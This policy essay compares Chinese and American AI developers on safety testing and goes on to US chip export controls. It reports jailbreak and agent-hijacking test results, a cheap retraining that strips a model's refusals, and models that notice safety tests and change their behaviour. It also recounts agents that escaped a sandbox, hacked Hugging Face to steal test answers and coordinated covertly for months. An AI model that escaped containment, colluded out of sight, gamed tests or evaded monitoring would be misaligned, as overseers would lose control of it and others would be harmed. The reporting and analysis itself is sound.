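By Anthropic's count, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these companies, and a company can test its models without publishing the results. But METR, an American testing organisation, found a similar gap. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that had published plans for handling severe risks from their models, none of them Chinese. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google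 DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also let METR examine the AI agents they used internally, for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

The most widely quoted comparison comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. In September 2025 it gave several models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents with instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow these instructions, and hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in the simulation.

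The US government wanted this result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI had tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its release, and that the Commerce Department's leaders then withheld the findings for months. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests, so it would be hard for CAISI to get away with inventing the numbers.

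DeepSeek's next major model did no better. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time. A published jailbreak for the previous model still worked on V4 Pro without changes. DeepSeek could have known about this weakness and apparently didn't fix it, which is worse than a high failure rate alone.

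In April 2026, researchers from Brown University, Imperial College London and several other institutions published an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but less likely to refuse dangerous requests. One tester cut its refusal rate from 100% to 5% by retraining it, which took ten hours' work and less than $500 of compute. Anthropic cites this assessment as independent, although some of the researchers came from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

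It's misleading to treat DeepSeek's 94% as typical of Chinese companies, because Z.ai has done better. CAISI tried 31 published hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. However, it never refused requests to develop working attacks on software when CAISI didn't state a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than American models did.

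### Misuse and alignment

These tests mostly measure how easily a person can get harmful help by typing a prompt. In its test of GLM-5.2, CAISI used 30 clearly malicious hacking requests and tried 30 published jailbreaks to find the one that worked best on each model. Other AI models then graded whether the answers fully complied. In biology, CAISI graded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so a model that confidently gave useless advice would look dangerous.

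CAISI also ran the Chinese models from downloaded copies, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes about the DeepSeek tests. This excluded any extra filters that a company applies on its own website, whereas the closed American models in the GLM-5.2 tests kept theirs. A criminal could also download GLM-5.2 and avoid such filters, so the comparison is useful even if it may seem unfair to Z.ai. The criminal could then retrain the model to stop refusing, as the tester did with Kimi K2.5, so even an open-weight model with a perfect score on these tests would have little protection against misuse.

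American safeguards aren't secure either. The UK AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But these now take much more work to find. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. American companies have made misuse slower and harder, which helps a lot if most would-be attackers aren't experts.

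We can't infer much about loss of control from any of this. A model that helps a terrorist is doing what a person asked, whereas loss of control involves an AI doing something harmful that nobody asked for. A perfectly obedient model would fail every test of whether it refuses harmful requests, and even a model that passed them all could have goals that its developers never intended.

Fewer studies have compared Chinese and American models on alignment, and their results are mixed. In one set of tests, Kimi K2.5 showed more misaligned behaviour than its American counterparts. But in a comparison of open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%, while two OpenAI models had rates of 47% and 59%. OpenAI's open-weight models aren't its best, so this comparison is weak evidence about which country's developers are more careful.

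Models from both countries may also behave better when they notice a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, put models in fictional situations where somebody threatened their goals or planned to shut them down. Several Chinese models noticed the test and changed their behaviour, and Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of this awareness. So neither country's developers can be confident that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use.

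### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It had reduced their safeguards against hacking so that it could see their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

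People initially thought that one or two OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that METR's investigation found about 700 had taken part over six days. They had coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's executives later admitted that agents had been working together for months before the attack.

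OpenAI says its own security team noticed the unusual activity. But Reuters' sources said the company did not know what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says OpenAI took a week or more after the first bad behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

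This is serious evidence against the idea that American companies have their models under control. OpenAI is one of the richest and most experienced AI developers in the world. It had good reason to watch closely because it was deliberately testing a dangerous ability, yet it missed hundreds of agents working together. The models seem to have been working only to pass a test. If they had been trying to copy themselves somewhere safe, they would have had a whole week to do it.

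The attack doesn't show that Chinese companies are any more careful. Their models were months behind in hacking, so they may have been less able to escape. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its database of AI incidents, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment in Britain the following month and reached the internet. The model did no direct harm, and the British testers had set up the environment incorrectly. But the escape suggests that models from either country will do this once they are capable enough.

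OpenAI was also more open about its failure than a company in its position might have been. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry then demanded more details. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Six days isn't long to investigate months of activity. Still, Hugging Face was free to publish, reporters found people willing to talk, and outside researchers could investigate from within the company. It's hard to be confident that the world would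 have learned as much about a similar attack by Alibaba's models.

### Chinese companies and rules

Chinese companies have become more careful about hacking in the past few months. The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. Few companies choose to make a product worse at something. Removing knowledge from training is also more promising for an open-weight model than teaching it to refuse. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about four months behind the best American models at hacking when it came out, so the change didn't make it harmless.

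Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it strengthened the model's safeguards and tested them with vetted security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using their best models for hacking and have set no end date for the restriction. Two weeks gives defenders some time to prepare, but once the parameters are public, Z.ai can't stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

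By January 2025, Chinese companies were making safety commitments much like those of Western developers (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). V4 Pro's failures suggest that DeepSeek, at least, hasn't put much effort into keeping those commitments.

The Chinese government pays more attention to dangerous AI than many Americans assume. In 2025, China set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its origins. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had warned about loss of control. It also covered the third edition of a national AI safety framework that month.

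The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests models for the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) covers deception, AI research that escapes human control, and models that copy themselves. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new national working group on AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

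Most of this is guidance and research, which companies can ignore. The second edition of the national framework, from 2025, was a technical document from a standards committee (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). China's revision of its Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal duties, and its guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly (*AI Safety in China #23*). Beijing is stricter about other harms, and has banned AI romantic partners for minors (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

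Chinese officials also seem to worry less about loss of control than about other dangers. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT, a state think tank, ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, though one that deserves long-term monitoring. CAICT also found that Chinese safety tests focus on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. A Chinese model can therefore pass many official safety tests without anyone checking whether it would resist being switched off.

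### Whether the CCP would stop a dangerous AI sooner

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the CCP would be quick to shut down an AI that nobody controlled, because it is preoccupied with keeping power and would see such an AI as a threat. He expected it to put officials in the relevant companies and government agencies to watch for one. If Shih is right, someone who thinks the CCP cares only about its own power should be more confident that it would stop a rogue AI.

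The CCP may be better placed than the American government to stop a dangerous model. An American president who wanted to shut down a company's best model would probably face lawsuits, angry investors and warnings about China, and a president might not believe in the danger in the first place. The CCP could shut down a Chinese model overnight. Its slogan that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" mainly concerns political control, but the Party also has reason to want AI that developers can control, because an AI that resists its developers would also resist the Party.

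But the CCP has sometimes put catching up ahead of control. After ChatGPT came out, officials drafted a rule requiring all training data to comply with censorship and reflect "core socialist values". The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that this would have set Chinese companies back by months, because early models learned from foreign websites full of banned material. The officials didn't put the rule into effect. If the CCP would compromise on censorship, which it cares about a great deal, to save a few months, it might well compromise on a danger that its own think tank considers a medium-to-low priority.

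The officials would also have to know that something was wrong. An engineer who reported a dangerous model might delay an important project and embarrass powerful people. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. A Chinese engineer would have to tell the right official privately and hope that the official passed the warning on. *AI Safety in China #20* reports that Chinese scholars have proposed legal protection for AI whistleblowers, which suggests that some people in China see the problem. CAICT finds serious risks in Chinese models but mostly publishes its results without naming the models, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so customers can't tell which ones to avoid.

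Leaders' willingness to shut down a dangerous AI helps only if they hear about the danger. To use invented numbers, if Chinese leaders heard about 30% of dangerous systems and shut down 90% of those, they would stop 27% of the total. If American leaders heard about 70% and shut down half of those, they would stop 35%. Small changes to these guesses would put China ahead, and nobody has good evidence for any of them.

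Another problem with Shih's argument is that the AI most likely to cause a disaster may be one that seems loyal. A power-seeking AI could win the CCP's trust by being very good at finding dissidents and predicting protests, and a leadership obsessed with its own survival would be reluctant to switch it off. The CCP would probably act fast against an AI that openly defied it, but American leaders would probably act against such an AI too.

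### Whether American companies have used their lead

American companies have been ahead of Chinese ones throughout the modern AI boom. If a lead makes developers more careful, there should be some sign of it by now.

The best example is how developers release models that are good at hacking. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to selected partners, who used the time to fix flaws in their software. That would have been much harder to justify if a Chinese company had been about to publish an equally good model. So a lead seems to let developers be somewhat more careful about who gets to use a new model. But Anthropic kept developing its successors in the meantime, and a company can lose control of a model it has never released, as OpenAI did.

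There is little sign that American companies have used their lead to develop AI more slowly. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and none of the leading companies paused. OpenAI did accept slower research after the attack on Hugging Face, when it introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". But it was responding to an accident, and the controls would have been just as sensible without a lead.

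In 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to stop by removing from its safety policy a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with industry-leading transparency and a fairly detailed safety policy, but urges it to reverse this "walk-back" and restore the credibility of its commitments. Max Tegmark, who runs the institute, wants developers to stop well short of superintelligence, so the institute was unlikely to approve of the change.

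A reasonable defence of Anthropic's decision is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But in 2026 the companies closest to overtaking Anthropic were American, and America's lead over China didn't make the old pledge easier to keep. The change should also make people more sceptical of Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

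Openness may be the clearest American advantage, but it isn't secure. Fudan University, summarising the 2026 AI Index, reports that major developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40, and that they have been disclosing less about their models' size and training data. Anyone who wants America to lead because its companies are more careful should want laws that make them publish their tests and report their accidents. Since the Hugging Face attack, Amodei has proposed slowing AI development, and Anthropic has promised to try its 14-day wait. Keeping that promise when OpenAI is about to overtake it would be better evidence of American care than anything so far.

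## How the race shapes export controls

Export controls are the main way the United States has tried to lengthen its lead by slowing China down. So far they have helped give America a huge advantage in compute, but its lead in models is much smaller than that advantage would suggest.

### What the controls cover

American controls apply to AI chips, the machines that make them and the special memory they need. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States in October 2022 banned sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was then two years old. The limits depend on how many calculations a chip can do per second and how fast data can move on and off it.

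The most important machines subject to export controls are the extreme ultraviolet lithography systems that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, so Washington needed Dutch cooperation. Washington also got Japan to restrict exports of its chipmaking tools. In December 2024, the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor quickly. A shortage of one part can leave others unused. McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could obtain 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips for lack of memory.

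The compute needed to train a frontier model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country that can't keep getting more chips should fall further behind. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also compares AI systems to "virtual employees". The number a country can run depends on its compute, so export controls might hold back China's economy and army even if its best model were as good as America's.

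### From the first ban to the H200

Before 2022, American officials mostly tried to stay a generation or two ahead of China in important technologies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, then said the new aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, as AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) recounts. The Biden administration tightened its limits on chip exports in 2023. In January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted chip sales to most of the world. That May, the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule.

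Nvidia had meanwhile designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits, and earned $12 billion to $15 billion from it in China in 2024. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the Commerce Department decided the H20 broke the rules after all, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The department reversed that decision in July. By then Chinese authorities were telling companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it.

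In December 2025 Trump went much further, saying he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Under January's rule, the Commerce Department considers each application separately, and China may buy at most half as many of each chip as American customers have bought. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calculates that this would allow about 890,000 H200s or their equivalent. The US government takes 25% of the price through an import tariff. It can't tax exports under the constitution, so the chips go from the factory in Taiwan to the United States for testing before they go on to China, and the tariff is charged when they enter the country.

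Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's AI chips, but Beijing kept the chips out for months. Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent.

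The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' renting of advanced American chips. Companies that can't buy the best chips have been using them over the internet in other countries' data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more than roughly the processing power of 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American.

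In December 2026 the United States still has a policy of licensing H200 sales, but Nvidia isn't making any, and the limits on renting are tighter than ever.

Many members of Congress want to go further. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, though the Senate had not passed it by May. The bill would treat renting a chip remotely as an export (Noah Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). It would therefore cover data centres inside the United States. The November rule probably misses these because selling a chip to an American data centre isn't an export. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that AI chips stay where the government has authorised them to be. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also unanimously approved a bill against distillation.

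### Whether the controls work

The most striking evidence that the controls are holding back China's chip industry is McGuire's forecast that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's future chips, as given in its published plans, by the number it might make. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expected the gap to grow to 17 times by the second half of 2027. Huawei's new chips for 2026 would do fewer calculations per second than its existing best chip.

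These percentages come from assumptions that favour Huawei. McGuire assumed it would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, double what seemed likely. With the likelier numbers, Huawei's share would be under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. But the forecast only compares what two companies make in a year, so it leaves out chips that China bought before the controls, imported legally or smuggled in.

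Anthropic's *2028* paper cites McGuire's percentages and an estimate, attributed only to "one study", that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls. AI Frontiers estimates that America now has nine to 12 times as much. If both estimates are right, tighter controls would mostly preserve America's advantage rather than increase it.

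Estimates of this advantage vary a lot because they measure different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips without adjusting for their quality. IFP, a think tank that opposes H200 sales, looks only at compute produced in 2026 and shows how much those sales could matter.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
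| AI Frontiers | All AI compute in early 2026 | 9–12 to 1 |
| Study quoted by Anthropic | Compute if America tightens controls | 11 to 1 |
| McGuire | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 to 1 |
| McGuire | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2027 | 50 to 1 |
| IFP | Compute made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21–49 to 1 |
| IFP | Compute made in 2026, with unlimited H200 sales | 1.2–6.7 to 1 |

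Chinese executives say the chip shortage hurts their companies. DeepSeek's founder has named the chip bans as the company's main problem, and McGuire notes that a DeepSeek technical paper of December 2025 again described compute as a constraint. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that getting restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These executives have reasons to exaggerate, because they want more chips and a shortage is a convenient excuse for being second. Chinese officials and state media also have a motive when they call the controls futile, as they tend to do, because they would like Washington to drop them. The executives are more believable, because companies in China have paid well above the list price for smuggled chips.

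Money is another constraint. Chan told Congress that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, lack capital as well as chips. McGuire thinks China's large cloud companies spend little mainly because there are few good chips for them to buy. Both explanations are plausible, so it is hard to say how much of the compute gap the controls have caused.

It is even harder to show that the controls have widened the lead in models. If frontier training runs grow 4.2-fold a year, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute should be about 19 months behind. The actual gap is three to eight months, and it hasn't grown much since 2023. So Chinese developers seem to have made up about a year through efficient methods, copying and rented chips. The calculation is crude, and the 19-month figure is probably too low, because Chinese companies use most of their compute to serve customers rather than train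 models.

Supporters of controls can fairly reply that the gap might have closed completely without them. The effects also take years to appear because chips last a long time. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the 2023 rules. If McGuire's forecast is right, the shortage should be getting much worse now. If Chinese models are still only a few months behind at the end of 2027, that will be good evidence that denying China compute does less than supporters expect.

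### How Chinese companies get round them

Smuggling may have supplied about a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. (The H100 has about the same processing power as the H200 but moves data more slowly.) The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

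Epoch's researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the first estimate, they added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which were equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. They then assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion, that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and allowed for false allegations and shipments that never arrived. That gave 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in smuggled chips by how many each seems to sell, which gave about 700,000. It's reassuring that the two figures are close, but both depend heavily on guesses about unobserved smuggling.

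Two of the documented cases account for most of the chips. In one, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, although the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had located about 86,000. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

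Huawei found another way around the controls. In 2023 and 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's AI chips, although the rules prohibited it from doing so. CNAS says Huawei probably ordered them through a front company called Sophgo. Some of the chips Huawei now sells as proof of China's progress may therefore contain dies made by TSMC.

Renting chips abroad was legal. A Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200, in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models in South-East Asia. Tan points out that INF Tech had enough chips to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one, so the danger comes from the larger renters. INF Tech's arrangement would still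 be several times over the limit in the November rule.

Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that, excluding rented compute, China has less than 5% as much compute as America in 2026. The January rule reportedly limited each Chinese buyer to 75,000 H200s, but the same company could rent any number of better chips.

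Distillation is another way round chip controls, because a company that copies an American model needs less compute to reach the same ability. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. It wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal and to help American companies share information about it. Anthropic also thinks tighter chip controls could seriously hamper distillation, because training the copy still takes a minimum amount of compute. Curbing distillation would also benefit Anthropic commercially, since it sells the models being copied. If Chan is right that distillation gives Chinese models only limited help, stopping it would lengthen America's lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

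Better enforcement would probably add months to the lead. By the same crude calculation as before, China would fall back between three and four months if it lost a third of its compute, and about six if it lost half. Those months would be valuable if they could determine who gets a decisive strategic advantage, or if America would use them to work on safety. But the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would require much more than catching smugglers.

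### Objections to the controls

Critics say that banning chips gives China a reason to make its own. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that this will eventually weaken American leadership. After America cut Huawei off in 2019, the company came back in 2023 with a phone containing an advanced Chinese-made processor. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards more than 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

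The controls seem to have made China more determined, but they also cover the machines and memory it lacks, which determination can't replace. McGuire thinks this is why China's best manufacturer, SMIC, is still stuck with a production process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Even ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that says broad chip bans hasten China's rise, wants to keep the controls on chipmaking tools. That makes sense, because selling China chips reduces the demand for Chinese ones, whereas selling it the tools would help it make them.

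How much this objection matters depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it arrives in 2029, having excellent chips in 2035 won't help China much. If it is decades away, America may be giving up a large market for a temporary advantage. A Brookings piece reaches roughly this conclusion, that the Trump administration may be right to loosen the controls if superintelligence isn't imminent.

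The controls also cost American companies money. China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls began. But Nvidia currently loses less by giving up China than those sales suggest, because it can sell more chips than its suppliers can help it make. TSMC's chief executive has said that its most advanced production capacity is about three times short of demand, and the H200 uses some of the same capacity as Nvidia's newer chips. IFP calculates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 better Blackwell chips for other customers. The loss will become much more serious if supply catches up with demand.

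Some critics of export controls argue that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek's success supports this, and the company has designed its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. But finding such methods also takes compute, as Anthropic argues, and American companies can apply what DeepSeek publishes using ten times as many chips. The shortage may therefore make Chinese researchers more inventive without giving them an overall advantage.

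The damage to trust in American suppliers is harder to dismiss. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the rules, but Washington blocked it and then unblocked it three months later. A Chinese company planning a data centre that will run for years can't rely on a supplier in that position. Governments elsewhere may also decide that American suppliers are unreliable. Tan warns that South-East Asian data centres might switch to Chinese chips if licensing becomes too much trouble, although China currently has few to spare. The November rule makes this more likely because it adds paperwork for Malaysian and Thai companies that have no Chinese customers.

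China can also retaliate, so America can't keep adding controls and assume that China will put up with them. When America extended its controls in 2025 to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, China restricted exports of rare earths, partly in response. China makes 93% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which American weapons makers need. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year.

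### Why China turned down the H200

Beijing's refusal to let in H200 chips was widely unexpected, because Chinese companies wanted them. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that in January 2026 customs officials told agents that H200s were not permitted to enter the country, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders. Beijing later let in a small number, and by November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. About 600,000 were still held in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large imports.

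Supporters of selling chips think the controls have already lost American chipmakers the Chinese market. Brookings' *Ball game's over* compares Beijing's behaviour now to how it treated Visa and Mastercard. China accepted a worse card network for years while its own UnionPay caught up, and Mastercard didn't process a domestic payment there until 2024. On this view, Beijing will accept weaker AI models now to have a world-class chip industry later, and no longer trusts America to keep supplying it.

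McGuire, by contrast, infers that China's refusal of the H20 must be a tactic for getting better chips, because Chinese companies need chips so badly. This looked right for a while, since America next offered the H200. But Beijing turned most of those down too. It may be holding out for Blackwell chips, though each further refusal makes it more likely that China is sincere about seeking self-sufficiency.

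Tan suggests a third explanation, that Beijing could refuse H200s because its companies could rent better chips abroad. The November rule will be a good test of this. If the rule works and Beijing then lets in the chips in Hong Kong, the refusal probably depended on renting. If Beijing still keeps them out, it must value its own chip industry more than the next generation of Chinese models. By Epoch's figures, those 600,000 chips equal nearly a third of all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025.

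The refusal is also evidence about whether China is racing. If its government expected superintelligence within two or three years and thought the winner would rule the world, it would be unlikely to leave that many chips in a warehouse. It might do so if it were preparing for a longer race and feared that America would cut off supplies at the decisive moment.

### What each position implies

People who want America to dominate usually want the tightest controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), saying "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale". But even Moolenaar has proposed allowing some sales of less advanced chips, as long as America's total compute stays at least ten times China's.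 And Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who also talks about winning, defended selling China Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. He and Moolenaar disagree about whether depending on American chips makes China weaker or stronger.

Those who want the world to run on American technology, as David Sacks did, have a reason to sell chips abroad. Huang, who was also defending his company's sales, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). People with this aim should oppose the November rule, since it could drive customers in five more countries towards Huawei. But they should support the controls on chipmaking tools, because Huawei can't take Nvidia's customers if it can't make enough chips. AI Frontiers proposes a compromise: America would sell only chips that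 match China's best widely available ones, and keep its total compute eight or nine times as large as China's.

Export controls lengthen America's lead without requiring American companies to speed up, which makes the controls attractive to people who want time for safety work. This is why Amodei wants an end to sales of powerful chips to China. By the crude calculation above, selling all 890,000 H200s that CNAS thinks the rule allows would shorten America's lead by about three months. That is close to the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed for companies. But the extra time helps safety only if at least one American company waits, so this argument for controls depends on domestic rules that require waiting.

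The same person might oppose the ban on renting. CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues for renting to keep America's edge permanently. The owner of a rented chip can cut off access, but nobody can take back a chip that is already in Shenzhen. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies might learn from hosting companies what Chinese developers are doing. If loss of control is the main worry, it is better for a dangerous training run to happen in a data centre that outsiders can watch and shut down. They would have to weigh that against the extra compute that renting gives China.

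A supporter of a treaty could favour or oppose export controls. Controls annoy Beijing, as its reaction to Amodei's slowdown plan suggests. But they also give America something to trade. In 2025 it suspended some of them in return for access to rare earths. Tan notes that Washington can use cloud controls only once, so a negotiator might have preferred to keep the November rule as a threat. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical, as its title indicates.

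China's refusal of the H200 supports the sceptics, because the United States will struggle to win concessions by offering chips that Beijing is keeping out. Beijing would surely concede far more for the machines to make its own chips. But such a deal would end America's advantage in compute within a few years, and hardly anyone in Washington, including those who want to sell chips, would agree to it.

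## How the race shapes release, regulation and pace at home

Fear of China is Washington's usual reason for wanting AI models released quickly and regulated lightly. In 2026 it also became a reason to keep models from the public. Selling its best model to everyone earns a company money to build the next one and wins foreign customers who might otherwise choose Chinese AI, but it also gives Chinese companies something to copy and foreign hackers a better tool.

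### Who gets to use the best models

When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, it gave up sales to give defenders a head start. Chinese progress limited how long that head start could last. About five months later, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at hacking, so keeping Mythos Preview private for a year would have done little more for defenders.

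In June the Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' use of two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, defended the restrictions as a way to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks US can keep AI*).

Critics complained that limits like these help China, and they have a point. A German bank that loses access to an American model overnight has a good reason to build its next product on a Chinese model it can download, such as Qwen or Kimi, which nobody can take away. A rule based on nationality is also better at stopping honest users than government hackers, who could open fraudulent accounts.

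But losing some customers for a few weeks may be worthwhile if defenders use the time well. Here too they had little time, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 at hacking by October. A limited release that lasts a few months and includes trusted companies in allied countries would probably bring most of the security benefit without driving those allies to Chinese models.

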